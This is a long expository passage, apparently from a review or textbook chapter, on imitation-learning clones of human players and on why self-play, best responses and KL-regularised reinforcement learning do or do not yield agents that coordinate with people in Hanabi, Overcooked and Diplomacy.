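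Many Hanabi positions also allow several human-like moves. The human's move was among the stronger two-player agents' two most probable moves 82 per cent of the time, and among their top four 95 per cent of the time.

Some errors also do more harm than others. Two clones might each fail to predict one human move in three. The first clone's errors are all harmless, such as giving a different but equally useful hint. Most of the second clone's errors are harmless too, but once in every 20 moves it plays a card that does not fit. If the whole team plays like this, a game of 65 moves will contain about three misplays, which is enough to lose.

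Making a clone a better player can lower its accuracy. When Dizdarević and colleagues trained another two-player clone further with a suitable penalty, its accuracy fell from 67 to about 61 per cent, while its average self-play score rose from 19.5 to 23.4. Among the methods whose predictions they tested in their public challenge, a clone trained on few games predicted human moves best but was the worst teammate.

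Held-out records also cannot contain situations that only the clone gets into. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compared prediction error with the results of 930 trials in which a robot arm had to pick up a ball. The policy with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 trials. In nearly all its failures, the arm never left its resting position. No demonstration could have shown the arm staying there, because the demonstrator always moved.

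Part of that ranking is an artefact, because Cowling measured the policies' errors over different lengths of future movement. Even so, two policies measured over the same length had almost equal errors but succeeded in 38 and 73 per cent of trials. Counting only the trials in which the arm started moving, they succeeded in 71 and 73 per cent. Cowling recommends reporting failures to start separately from success after starting, much as one should separate lost Hanabi games from the rest. Here, separating them also helped identify the repair. The recordings began with the demonstrator sitting idle, and removing those periods raised one policy's success rate from 5 to 49 per cent.

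### The most probable move or a random draw

Accuracy depends only on the clone's most probable move, so it is the same whether the clone plays that move or draws one at random according to its probabilities. The results can be very different, however. Suppose that on every move a clone gives a 2 per cent probability to a blunder that loses a life. A team of clones that draw their moves at random will make 1.3 such blunders in 65 moves on average and lose about one game in seven, while a team that always plays the most probable move will make none of these blunders.

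Taking the most probable move can let a clone outscore the people it copied, as with the weaker chess clone. Hu and colleagues trained a clone on about 235,000 two-player games from the website BoardGameArena, and its accuracy was 64 per cent. The human games had an average score of 15.88, but the clone averaged 19.72 in self-play, which the researchers attributed partly to its taking the most probable move.

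Both figures are close to those of the two-player clones of Dizdarević and colleagues. But Hu and colleagues' clone scored about four points above the average of its data, while the two-player clones scored about four points below the average of theirs. Much of this difference probably comes from the data. Hu and colleagues kept every game from a certain period, whereas Dizdarević and colleagues' data has no lost games and comes from a community that teaches its conventions.

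In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied the effect in chess by training models on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. When the models almost always took their most probable move, the 1000 and 1300 models reached about 1500, mainly because they chose much better moves in a small number of positions. The 1500 model did not surpass its players, and the researchers suspect that its data had too little variety for individual mistakes to cancel out. They also proved, in a simplified setting, that a perfect copy of a group cannot outscore the group's best member if it samples moves according to their probabilities.

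A clone that always takes its most probable move may wait forever if that move is to wait and waiting changes nothing. Overcooked clones trained on limited human data can favour one action so strongly that they stall unless something disturbs them at random, according to *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026). The self-play test is therefore worth running both with and without the rule of always taking the most probable move.

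### Checking one convention at a time

A clone can do well on average even if it has lost a rare convention. In Hanabi, one way to detect such a loss is to compare how often plays fail with how often they would be expected to fail if the hints were read literally. Fukushima and colleagues made this comparison in games between people and three artificial partners. With all three, people chose cards that would be expected to fail 38 to 41 per cent of the time on a literal reading. Only 14 per cent of plays failed with one partner that considered the player's likely response when choosing hints, compared with 34 per cent with a partner that did not.

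Plays that fail less often than predicted do not prove that the players share a convention, because a partner who simply hints at playable cards has the same effect. The measure is also uninformative if an agent plays only cards that are certain to fit, because the predicted and actual failure rates are then both zero, whatever its partner's hints were meant to convey.

Fukushima and Puphal's small-data clone lost every game with a copy of itself, so they tested its conventions with a strong artificial partner. When the clone played its newest card without any hint about that card, the play failed 95.5 per cent of the time, though the clone made few such plays, so the exact figure is uncertain. These plays made up only about one in a hundred in its training data, so a clone could get all of them wrong and lose almost no accuracy.

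### From symptom to remedy

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, advises checking data coverage, the length of history the clone receives, the training choices and the change in conditions at deployment before blaming supervised learning itself. For clones that must work with partners, the main possibilities are these:

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test to confirm it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
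| Accuracy is much lower on held-out games than on training games | Too few games for the network | Retrain on half the games and see how far held-out accuracy falls | More games, or a network less able to memorise |
| Accuracy is good and surviving games score well, but many games fail completely | Right conventions, with fatal errors in unfamiliar situations | Add stronger partners who share the conventions, and see whether misplays cluster | Reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving human play |
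| Total failures are rare, but scores are mediocre throughout | Missing planning | Let the clone search ahead during play | Search, or reinforcement learning with the same penalty |
| Self-play is good, but cross-play with some human groups is poor | Several conventions in the data, of which the clone uses one | Test it with partners from each group separately | An agent that observes its partner and adapts |
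| Results are poor even beside a partner who shares the main conventions | False cues, or lost rare conventions | Retrain without earlier actions as input, and measure failures by convention | Hide the false cue, or collect more examples of the rare situations |
| The clone stands still or repeats itself | Idle periods in the data, or one dominant action | Draw moves at random and see whether play resumes | Cut the idle periods, or add a little randomness |
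| The clone plays much worse when it draws moves at random | Some probability on blunders | Check how probable the losing moves were | Take the most probable move, or exclude unlikely ones |

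## Why ordinary reinforcement learning does not repair a clone

In reinforcement learning, an agent practises in the situations that its own moves create, which is the practice a clone lacks. Three simple ways to provide it are to ignore the human data and train a new agent in self-play, to start self-play from the clone's weights, or to keep the clone fixed as a partner and train a best response to it. Both kinds of self-play tend to produce agents that coordinate badly with people, even when they play well with copies of themselves. A best response does considerably better, but it can learn to rely on reactions that the clone has and people don't.

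### Self-play from scratch

In the road experiment of Lerer and Peysakhovich, self-play settled on the left in some runs and on the right in others. The corridor example shows how this happens. If two copies of a policy meet there and each keeps left with probability p, they pass safely with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is lowest at p = 0.5 and reaches 1 at p = 0 and p = 1. Training therefore pushes p towards the nearer end, and small chance differences early on decide the side. Once both copies always keep right, the reward will not change their behaviour, even if everyone else in the building keeps left.

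Self-play works well in chess and Go because an opponent's mistake can only help the agent, but in a cooperative game a partner's mistake can hurt both players. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small games. In the competitive game, the agent assumes a perfect opponent and picks the branch that guarantees at least 3 points, then gets 7 when the human errs. In the cooperative game, the agent assumes a perfect partner and picks the branch that could give 8, but the human errs and both get 1, the worst result in the game.

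Diplomacy allows a test of both cases with one method. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent trained entirely in self-play. On each turn, one network proposes plausible orders for every player and another estimates how good the resulting positions would be. A search then looks for an approximate equilibrium among the proposals, and training adjusts both networks to match the search's results. DORA also tries altered versions of its best orders, in case the first network missed better ones.

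In a two-player version of the game, France against Austria, DORA averaged 87 per cent over 26 games against five leading players, including the one ranked first. This version is zero-sum, so all equilibria have the same value and it does not matter which one self-play finds.

It does matter with seven players, who need each other's help. Each test placed one copy of an agent among six copies of another, so an equal share of the score would be 14.3 per cent. SearchBot, an earlier agent, searches with networks trained on human games. The "human-start agent" had the same kind of self-play training as DORA, but it started from networks trained to imitate human play.

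| One copy of | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs | Among six human-start agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Human-start agent | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

DORA is not a weak player, since a lone SearchBot among DORAs scores almost nothing. But a lone DORA among SearchBots scores less than an equal share. When Bakhtin and colleagues trained a second DORA from a different random start, a single copy of either version scored only 3 to 8 per cent against six copies of the other. Both versions had the same training method, so they had most likely settled on different conventions.

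Such mismatches are harmful in Diplomacy because a supporting order works only if it exactly matches the move the other unit makes. Two allies may have two equally good ways to attack a neighbour, but if each prepares for a different one, the support is wasted.

DORA later played with people in a tournament that Bakhtin and colleagues ran for their 2022 study. It averaged 13 per cent over 50 games, each against six humans, and ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games. That is close to an equal share, so its tactics still had some value, but it performed far worse than in the two-player game, which it had dominated. Three expert players reviewed some of the games without knowing which agent they were judging. One wrote that DORA seemed to misjudge what humans would probably do, and another that it attacked too many players at once without allowing for how they would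 react.

### Self-play that starts from the clone

If 90 per cent of people keep right in the corridor, a clone of them starts out keeping right about 90 per cent of the time, and self-play should then train it to keep right every time. One might therefore expect self-play that starts from a clone to preserve human conventions while removing the clone's mistakes.

Self-play causes trouble in a larger game because both copies of the clone change together. Suppose people rarely use a certain Hanabi hint, and a clone begins to use it for a new purpose. Its copy learns the new meaning at the same time, so the team's score rises and training reinforces the new use. A human partner would still read the hint in the old way. Although training starts from the clone's weights, nothing in the reward brings the policy back to human conventions once it has left them.

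The human-start Diplomacy agent shows both the benefit and the drift. After 50,000 training updates, it scored 36.3 per cent against six SearchBots, whereas an agent with a similar network and search, but no self-play training, scored 13.9 per cent. With further training, its score fell to 34.3 per cent after 100,000 updates and 28.4 per cent after 300,000. Against six copies of DipNet, the clone that Paquette and colleagues trained, its score fell from 45.6 to 35.9 per cent over the same period.

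During its training games, that agent could consider only orders that a frozen clone proposed, which also helped it stay near human play. Without this restriction, a similar agent scored 20.5 per cent among SearchBots after 100,000 updates, compared with 34.3 per cent with it. Stopping early and freezing the proposals both act as crude anchors. Stopping early also requires a good human proxy, because the self-play score does not indicate when to stop.

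In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues tested the drift more directly by following several agents through training. They measured each agent's score against six copies of HedgeBot, another search agent built on human data. They also measured how often the agent's most probable orders matched the orders people gave in about 630 held-out games. All the agents used the same search when playing, so the comparison isolates the effect of training.

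DORA and DNVI, an agent that started from the clone, both moved away from human play as training continued. Both did far worse on the two measures than an agent trained with a penalty for leaving human play. In a varied population of other agents, DNVI scored 15 per cent and DORA 13, each with a standard error of one point. Starting from the clone had therefore left DNVI with little advantage over DORA, which was trained without human games. The version of DNVI with frozen proposals scored 20 per cent.

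#### The zero-penalty control in Hanabi

Cornelisse and colleagues note that regularised self-play with a penalty weight of zero is the same as ordinary self-play. Dizdarević and colleagues' three-player Hanabi control used a weight of zero, so it also tests ordinary self-play that starts from a clone. It scored only 3.99 with copies of itself and 6.93 with two of their human proxies.

The control's score fell sharply at the start of training, then recovered slowly without levelling off. One likely cause is that the algorithm also has to learn to estimate how good each situation is. That estimate starts untrained, so early updates can damage a working policy. Training also damaged the control's ability to coordinate with the clone. A team of one clone and two copies of the control did worse than three copies of the control, even though the clone scores higher than the control in self-play.

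Dizdarević and colleagues caution that this collapse in self-play does not happen with other training settings. They kept the proxy's settings so that only the penalty would differ. The 3.99 is therefore a poor guide to what unregularised self-play can achieve.

In their two-player experiment, a zero-penalty agent trained from a different clone with different settings did become competent. In 5,000 self-play games it never lost all its lives or scored below 13, and its average score was higher than the 19.53 of the clone it started from. Yet it coordinated badly with that clone, and its accuracy on held-out human moves fell from 67 to 33 per cent. Its average loss on those moves rose from 0.47 to 7.4, equivalent to giving every human move a probability of about 0.0006. Better training settings can prevent the collapse in skill, but they did not preserve the human conventions.

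### Overcooked with a clone as the partner

Keeping the clone fixed prevents the two players from drifting together to a new convention. If the clone in the corridor keeps right 90 per cent of the time, an agent that keeps right earns 0.9 on average and one that keeps left earns 0.1. The reward now depends on what people do, to the extent that the clone has learned it.

Carroll and colleagues tested this idea in Overcooked, in five kitchens that make different demands:

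- **Cramped Room** is so small that the cooks easily collide.
- **Asymmetric Advantages** places each cook closer to a different part of the work.
- **Coordination Ring** makes the cooks travel around a loop without blocking each other.
- **Forced Coordination** removes the risk of collisions, but neither cook can serve a dish alone.
- **Counter Circuit** rewards passing onions over a counter instead of carrying them around it.

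The researchers recorded games played by pairs of people recruited online. They discarded unfinished games and those that scored less than roughly what one person could manage alone, which left 12 to 17 games per kitchen, each about 1,200 steps long. They split these randomly into two groups and trained clones on each. The agent trained with a clone from one group and was tested with a clone from the other, which served as the human proxy, so that it did not train with the exact partner it would meet in the test.

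Some clones repeated the same action endlessly, such as walking into each other, so the researchers added a hand-written rule that made a clone take a random action whenever it had stayed in the same position for three or more steps. They saw no other significant effect on the clones' behaviour, but the agents were trained and tested with a clone plus this rule. In the first three kitchens, most clones paired with themselves scored about as much as an average person, but they scored much less in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

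In most kitchens, a best-response agent that trained with a competent clone from the start never learned to cook well, because it could collect reward while the clone did the work. Training therefore began with self-play, and the clone gradually replaced the agent's copy of itself. In Forced Coordination, where an agent earns no reward unless it contributes, training started with the clone.

They compared the best response with the clone, a self-play agent and an agent from population-based training, in which three agents trained with one another and altered copies of the best replaced the worst. They also trained a best response to the test proxy itself as an upper reference.

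The self-play and population agents did very well with partners trained the same way, but with the proxy they struggled to match the clone. The best response did better than both and came closer to the upper reference, with the clone usually in between. This test probably favours the best response, because its training partner had the same design as the proxy and learned from the same pool of players.

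#### The trial with people

Sixty people then played all five kitchens, and each person played with only one type of agent. The best response scored higher than the other two types in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. Across all kitchens, it did significantly better than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population agent (p < 0.01). In some cases, a person playing with the best response scored more than two people had scored together.

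The self-play agents often failed because they did not adapt to their partners. In Asymmetric Advantages, they used only the top pot, so they stood waiting for soup from it while the person filled the bottom one. The best response used both pots. In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population agents usually stuck to one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The best response often adapted to the person's route when carrying onions, though it kept to the shorter path when fetching soup.

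The advantage was smaller than in simulation, and Carroll and colleagues suggest this was because people learned to work around the self-play agents. In Cramped Room, for example, those agents always delivered soup by the same route, even with someone in the way, and people learned to move. The clone could not adapt like this, so the adaptation did not appear in the simulations, and the best response could not learn to use it.

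The result also depends somewhat on which games are included. The researchers removed 41 games because they were incomplete or because the person did nothing, mainly watched the agent, or got in its way. With these games included, the advantage over the population agent remained significant, but the advantage over the self-play agent fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). Both analyses are informative, since people also test agents' limits in the real world.

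The trial did not pair people with the clone. The researchers argue that the best response would probably have beaten the clone, because the best response sometimes beat pairs of humans and a clone rarely outscores the people it imitates. This is plausible, but a clone can outscore the players in its data, as the Hanabi clone of Hu and colleagues did by always taking its most probable move.

It is also uncertain whether the agent benefited from learning about humans in particular. A clone acts more randomly than a self-play partner, so training with one may have helped only by exposing the agent to more situations. The researchers think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because population-based training should also have provided variety but did not help, though they do not rule it out. A population of three similar agents is a weak test of whether variety helps, and the rule for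 freeing stuck clones adds some randomness.

### How a best response exploits the clone

A best response is optimal if the clone is a perfect model of the human partner, as Hu and colleagues point out. A short calculation shows how much error it can tolerate. Let J(a, clone) be the average score of agent a with the clone and J(a, human) its average score with people. Suppose these two scores differ by at most δ for every possible agent. If b is the best response to the clone and a* is the best agent for people, then

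J(b, human) ≥ J(b, clone) − δ ≥ J(a*, clone) − δ ≥ J(a*, human) − 2δ

The middle step holds because no agent scores higher with the clone than b does. If δ is half a point, the best response scores at most one point less than the ideal agent.

The clone can't be relied on to be accurate with every possible agent, because some agents will lead it into situations outside its training distribution, where its actions are guesses. Reinforcement learning searches for the agents that score highest with the clone rather than sampling agents at random, so it tends to find errors in the clone that happen to raise the score.

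Suppose a normal hint gets the right response from the clone 90 per cent of the time. There are also 30 strange signals that no human uses. The clone's reaction to each is fixed but arbitrary, with an independent 5 per cent chance of being the response the agent needs. The probability that at least one of these signals works every time is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79 per cent. If the agent finds one during training, it will use that signal instead of the normal hint. With a person whose reaction to the signal is equally arbitrary, it would succeed only 5 per cent of the time, compared with about 90 per cent for the normal hint.

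Hu and colleagues describe the same danger in Hanabi. During training, the best response may develop new conventions that the clone has no well-defined response to, and then exploit whatever the clone does. People who encounter these conventions may become confused, abandon their normal way of playing or even quit.

Their best response scored 23.19 with a clone that averaged only 19.72 in self-play. A regularised best response scored about the same, 23.0 to 23.3, but with stronger partners that averaged 21.8 to 22.7 in self-play. The researchers think the high score with such a weak partner suggests that the agent may have overfitted to the clone. The score does not prove this, because a good partner can also raise the score without overfitting, by keeping the game in situations like those in the clone's training data.

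A second indication is that best responses can match human moves much less often than the clones they train with. Dizdarević and colleagues trained best responses to clones that had learned from 1,000 Hanabi games. In the two-player game, the clones matched 46 per cent of held-out human moves and the best responses matched 25 per cent. With three players, the figures were 40 and 7 per cent. A good partner need not play exactly as a person would, and these best responses lacked the clones' memory of earlier turns, which probably accounts for part of the gap. They had also begun training in self-play, so some of their habits may predate training with the clone. Still, a human partner would have little experience to help interpret moves this unusual.

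An agent can also adapt too closely to the clone's mistakes. If a clone misreads the finesse half the time, an agent trained with it may learn never to use one, although an experienced human would have understood it. In Diplomacy, Bakhtin and colleagues argue that a best response to the clone misjudges some positions because it is optimised for players who blunder as often as the clone does. This matters most in positions that require accurate defence, where people are less likely than the clone to blunder.

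Their best response, BRBot, was nevertheless a good player. It averaged 23 per cent in the tournament with people, ten percentage points more than DORA, and ranked sixth of 43. The expert reviewers mostly respected its tactics but found its cooperation poor. One said it signalled to every rival at once that it wanted an alliance, which made the signals uninformative. Another said its support orders sometimes seemed to invite other players to take BRBot's own supply centres. BRBot may have learned such orders because they earned reward with the clone, but the reviews cannot confirm this.

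Hu and colleagues call the best response a strong and established baseline, and it did well in their Hanabi trials with people, so any more elaborate method should have to beat it.

Training longer with the same clone would not fix the clone's errors and would give the agent more time to find them. Carroll and colleagues suggest periodically recording people playing with the current agent and retraining the clone on those games. This would show how people react to the agent's unusual moves, but like DAgger, it requires new human play in every round.

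## How a penalty for leaving human play changes the objective

Regularised reinforcement learning subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward at every move for departing from the anchor policy. This discourages the agent from exploiting a clone's quirks, because an unusual move must bring enough extra reward to offset the penalty.

### The objective and its solution

Write π for the agent's policy, τ for the anchor policy and Q(a) for the value of action a, which is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it. For a single decision, the agent maximises its expected reward minus the penalty:

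Σ π(a) · Q(a) − λ · D(π ‖ τ)

Over a whole game, the agent adds up reward minus penalty for every situation it reaches, and Q(a) then includes future penalties as well as future reward. The best policy for one decision has a short formula:

π\*(a) = τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, take logarithms of the formula and solve for the value, which gives Q(a) = λ ln π\*(a) − λ ln τ(a) + λ ln Z. Put this into the objective, and the terms in τ cancel, leaving

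λ ln Z − λ · D(π ‖ π\*)

Z does not depend on the agent's choice of π, and a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π\* is the only policy that maximises the objective. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves the same result with calculus. The proof assumes the values are fixed, but in a game they depend on the partner, who may be learning too.

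The formula multiplies each of the anchor's probabilities by a factor that grows with the action's value. If two Hanabi hints are equally valuable, the agent chooses between them in the same proportions as the anchor. If one move is worth 10 points less than another, a λ of 1 cuts its odds against the other move by a factor of about 22,000. The anchor therefore determines how the agent chooses between conventions that work equally well, while the reward makes mistakes that lose many points very unlikely. This suits a clone that has the right conventions but sometimes makes moves that lose the game.

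When λ is very large, all the factors are close to 1 and the agent plays like the clone. When λ is very small, the agent almost always chooses the action with the highest value, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. "Large" and "small" are relative to the size of the rewards, since doubling every reward and λ together leaves the best policy unchanged.

Actions that the anchor rarely takes need a large advantage in value before the agent takes them often. If the anchor gives one action a probability of 0.9 and another 0.0001, the rare action must be worth 9.1λ more before the agent takes both equally often. If the anchor gives an action zero probability, the agent never takes it, whatever the reward. *SAGE* (2026) describes how training language models to solve problems concentrates on what the reference model already does often and neglects good alternatives that it seldom tries. In teamwork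 this partly helps, because a partner may not understand a move that people never make. But it also discourages harmless improvements that are missing from the data.

### Two conventions, one of them human

Suppose two players each choose A or B at the same time. Each earns 1.0 if both choose A, 1.1 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. People usually choose A, so the anchor plays A 90 per cent of the time and B 10 per cent.

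If the partner plays B with probability b, then A is worth 1 − b and B is worth 1.1b, so B is better when b exceeds 10/21, or about 48 per cent. Two copies of a policy that begin at 50:50 will therefore move towards B in plain self-play and end up earning 1.1 together. With a partner who plays like the anchor, always playing B earns only 0.11, always playing A earns 0.90, and the clone itself earns 0.82.

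Now apply the penalty to both players. From the formula, the odds of playing B rather than A are

odds of B = (1/9) · exp((2.1b − 1)/λ)

The 1/9 is the anchor's odds, and 2.1b − 1 is the value of B minus the value of A. Each player responds to the other, so we calculate the odds from the current b, convert them into a new b, and repeat until b stops changing.

The hardest case for the human convention is when both players start by playing B 95 per cent of the time. With λ = 0.3, the share of B falls to 75 per cent, then 44, 8, 0.7 and 0.4, where it stays. With λ = 0.2, it falls only to 94 per cent and settles at 93.

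| λ | Stable share of B near A | Stable share of B near B | Starting share of B needed to end near B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain self-play) | 0% | 100% | More than 48% |
| 0.1 | Almost 0% | Almost 100% | More than 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.08% | 93% | More than 85% |
| 0.3 | 0.4% | None | Always ends near A |
| 1 | 4% | None | Always ends near A |

The stable point near B disappears at λ = 0.3 because neither player plays B often enough to keep the other there. Even if the partner always plays B, the penalty limits the agent to playing B 81 per cent of the time. That makes B less valuable to the partner, who then plays it less often, and both players gradually return to A.

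The disappearance happens at a λ of about 0.203. Above that value, the penalty determines which convention training reaches, while below it the penalty only makes the other convention harder to reach and the result still depends on the starting point. Starting from the clone would lead to A at any λ in this game, because the clone plays B 10 per cent of the time, which is below every threshold in the table. But a large game offers many more ways to drift, and the Diplomacy agents that started from a clone still moved away from human play.

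At λ = 0.2, an agent at the stable point near B earns only 0.17 with a human-like partner, even though its objective includes a penalty. Training with a penalty therefore does not guarantee good coordination. Too strong a penalty also reduces the reward, though by less in this example. The agent earns 0.87 with the human-like partner at λ = 1, compared with 0.90 at λ = 0.3, because it copies more of the human habit of sometimes playing B.

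Recent theory helps explain why the penalty has to be so strong. In *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent*, Chen and Zhang (2026) study games in which a single function, called a potential, tracks what any player gains by changing policy. Any pair of policies that maximises the potential is then an equilibrium. In the A/B game, the potential is the shared reward minus both players' penalties. At λ = 0.2, it is 0.96 at the stable point near A and 0.20 at the one near B. A method that always found the maximum would therefore choose A, and would switch to B only if λ fell below about 0.023. Players who improve step by step can get stuck near B, and preventing this takes a penalty about nine times that threshold.

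The anchor also has to stay frozen. Many reinforcement learning algorithms include a KL penalty for moving away from the learner's own current policy, to make each update gradual. In the A/B game, that penalty would slow the move towards B but not prevent it, because each update would start from where the last one ended. Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, combined such a penalty with a bonus for playing randomly. In a zero-sum game, the policies settled with a bonus weight of 0.5 but cycled at 0.3. The strength of regularisation there determines whether play settles, but it does not select a human convention.

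### Which policy comes first

The formula above puts the agent's policy first in the KL divergence. Adding a third action, C, that people almost never take shows what changes if the anchor comes first. The anchor now plays A 90 per cent of the time, B just under 10 per cent and C 0.01 per cent. One agent always plays A. Another plays C 10 per cent of the time and otherwise keeps the human mixture of A and B.

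| | Agent that always plays A | Agent that plays C one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's policy first, D(π ‖ τ) | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Anchor first, D(τ ‖ π) | Infinite | 0.10 |

The divergence weights each action by its probability under whichever policy comes first. If the agent's policy comes first, the penalty is large when the agent does something people hardly ever do, but small when it drops a human habit. Putting the anchor first reverses this, so the penalty is large when the agent drops anything people do and small when it adds something new. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes the two orders in much the same way for language models.

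For an agent that must work with people, C is probably the worse fault, because a partner would not know how to respond to it. Putting the agent's policy first discourages C and lets the agent stop making human blunders. Putting the anchor first instead keeps the whole range of human behaviour, including blunders. A designer may want this for simulated traffic that should contain every kind of driver, and Cornelisse and Vinitsky use this order in their driving work.

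*TMPO* (2026), which deals with diffusion models, goes further and overstates the difference by saying that, with the agent's policy first, the agent can collapse onto a single behaviour without any penalty. A dropped action adds nothing to the sum, but the remaining actions become more probable than they were under the anchor, and this adds to the penalty. The penalty for always playing A is 0.11 because people nearly always play A. For an agent that kept only one of ten equally common human habits, it would be 2.3.

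The order matters less when the divergence is small. Pinsker's inequality implies that if the divergence in either order is 0.02, no action's probability has changed by more than 10 percentage points.

With the anchor first, the best policy also has a different formula. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, give it as

π(a) = λ · τ(a) / (α − Q(a))

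where α is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the partner in the original A/B game is fixed and plays like the anchor. With λ = 0.3, this formula gives B a probability of 2.8 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent when the agent's policy comes first. With λ = 0.03, it still gives B 0.4 per cent, while the other formula gives it less than one chance in a trillion. Putting the anchor first therefore makes the agent much slower to give up human habits, even bad ones.

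There is little direct evidence on which order produces better partners. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* reports better results with the agent's policy first when training a language model on mathematics, probably because the other order kept the model's output too random. Jacob and colleagues put the anchor first in chess and Go and the agent's policy first in Diplomacy, and did not find the exact form critical.

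### Where the anchor is guessing

The penalty applies in every position the agent reaches, including those that appear in no human game. It is still useful there, but the anchor's probabilities are extrapolated from human games and may be wrong. The penalty is too weak if they are spread too evenly across actions, and too strong if they are concentrated on too few.

The penalty is weak if the anchor spreads its probability too evenly across moves. For example, if a clone gives 20 moves equal probability in an unfamiliar Hanabi position, the penalty for choosing any of them would be at most 3.0λ, because ln 20 is 3.0. The agent could then adopt an invented signal with little penalty.

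An agent can also be close to the clone without being close to people. Suppose people never make a certain move, but a cautious clone gives it a probability of 1 per cent. The clone is still an excellent model of people by the standard of its training, since D(people ‖ clone) is only 0.01. An agent that matches the clone exactly incurs no penalty, but D(agent ‖ people) is infinite because the agent sometimes makes a move that people never make. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) uses an example of this kind to show that D(agent ‖ people) can be large even when D(people ‖ clone) and D(agent ‖ clone) are both small.

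They also prove a more worrying result about an ideal imitator whose predictions draw on every computable explanation of the human data. After something happens for the first time, this imitator still assigns some probability to people behaving quite differently from before. Some policy can therefore always earn almost the maximum reward while keeping the total penalty below a fixed limit, even if people would never act that way. The limit is lower when the reward and the new event are simpler to describe. More human data raises it only very slowly, as the simplest events that have not yet occurred become more complicated.

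Real clones are not ideal imitators, and in a game with a well-designed reward, a high score is usually what the designer wants. The argument is more serious when the reward leaves out something important, such as whether a partner can follow what the agent is doing. Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but they had no practical version to test.

*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) found in simulated robot tasks that an overconfident clone makes the penalty too strong. The clones predicted a bell curve over each continuous action, such as how far to turn a joint. The penalty includes the squared distance between the agent's average action and the clone's, divided by 2σ², where σ is the width of the clone's curve. If σ shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01, the same distance adds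 100 times as much to the penalty.

The clone's standard deviation, σ, fell almost to zero away from the demonstrations, where it should have been large because the clone had no data. The penalty therefore pulled the agent hardest towards the clone's worst predictions, which made learning slow and unstable. Setting a minimum for σ keeps the penalty from exploding, but the penalty still pulls the agent towards a poor action. Rudner and colleagues got much better results with an anchor based on Gaussian processes, a statistical method whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data.

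Games with a fixed list of moves can have the same problem. Suppose a clone gives a losing move a probability of 0.99 and the only saving move 0.001. The agent prefers the saving move only if it is worth at least 6.9λ more than the losing one. In Hanabi with λ = 1, the agent will prefer the saving move if it avoids a loss of 20 points, but will usually copy the clone's mistake if the saving move is worth only two or three points more.

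### Observationally augmented self-play

Observationally augmented self-play, an earlier method by Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), uses human moves directly, without a clone. The agent maximises its self-play reward plus λ times the sum of ln π(a) over a small set of its future partners' recorded moves. This is the method that needed only 20 observed moves to learn which side of the road a group drove on.

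The added term amounts to a KL divergence penalty with the human policy as the first argument, estimated from records of human play. It applies only in the recorded situations, so in new ones the agent gets no direct guidance but also avoids the bad guidance that a clone's predictions could give. To cover those new situations, Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that the partners already follow some stable convention, and that self-play will find the rest of a convention once the agent has learned a few of its moves.

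Their language experiment tested the second assumption. A speaker knows which of three landmarks is the goal and sends one of 20 symbols to a listener, who has to move there. Even if each landmark gets just one symbol, different from the others, there are 6,840 possible codes (20 × 19 × 18), so agents from separately trained pairs communicated poorly with each other. Copying recorded messages was enough for the speaker, because it only had to match three landmarks to three symbols. A cloned listener failed badly, because it also had to learn to move. Adding a fairly small number of observations to self-play produced both good speakers and good listeners.

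In their version of the Stag Hunt, two players move around a grid with two plants and a stag. A player who steps on a plant earns 1 point. If both players step on the stag together, each earns 5, but a player who gets there alone earns nothing. Untrained partners rarely hunt, so every pair trained by ordinary self-play ended up collecting plants. To obtain partners who hunted, the researchers trained some agents with altered rewards. New agents trained in the original game, with a moderate number of these partners' moves as data, often learned to hunt too. They scored more with the hunters than two agents from ordinary self-play scored with each other.

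Human data can therefore lead training to a convention that it would rarely find without them. In the A/B game, the data favour the convention that gives slightly less reward, while in the Stag Hunt they favour the one that gives much more. In both games, the method favours the convention the partners use, whether or not it is the better one.

Lerer and Peysakhovich also proved a result for a simplified version in which two players take turns choosing a best response and the recorded moves affect only their starting policies. The proof covers games in which a player gains more from following a convention the more closely the partner follows it, as in the A/B game. In these games, recorded moves never reduce the set of starting points that lead to the partners' convention, and at least one observation always enlarges it. Data used this way move the starting point, while a permanent penalty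 changes the threshold it has to cross.

A permanent imitation term can also create stable outcomes that the original game does not have. Suppose five players each choose A or B and earn a point for every other player who makes the same choice. Normally, all five settle on the same choice. If the imitation term keeps one player on A, the other four can still settle on B. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest avoiding this by reducing the term's weight, λ, to zero during training, although a fixed weight caused no visible problems in their experiments. Reducing λ would also help in the A/B game once the players had settled near A, because they would then stop playing B altogether.

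AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program from the same year, was closer in form to the modern method because its self-play training included a KL penalty for diverging from a cloned policy. According to Jacob and colleagues, that penalty was meant to help AlphaStar explore and keep its strategies varied, whereas they wanted the penalty to make an agent play more like people.

### Tree search already contains a penalty

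Jacob and colleagues call their approach piKL, for policy-regularised KL. They began by observing that Monte Carlo tree search, the standard way for game programs to look ahead, already contains an anchor.

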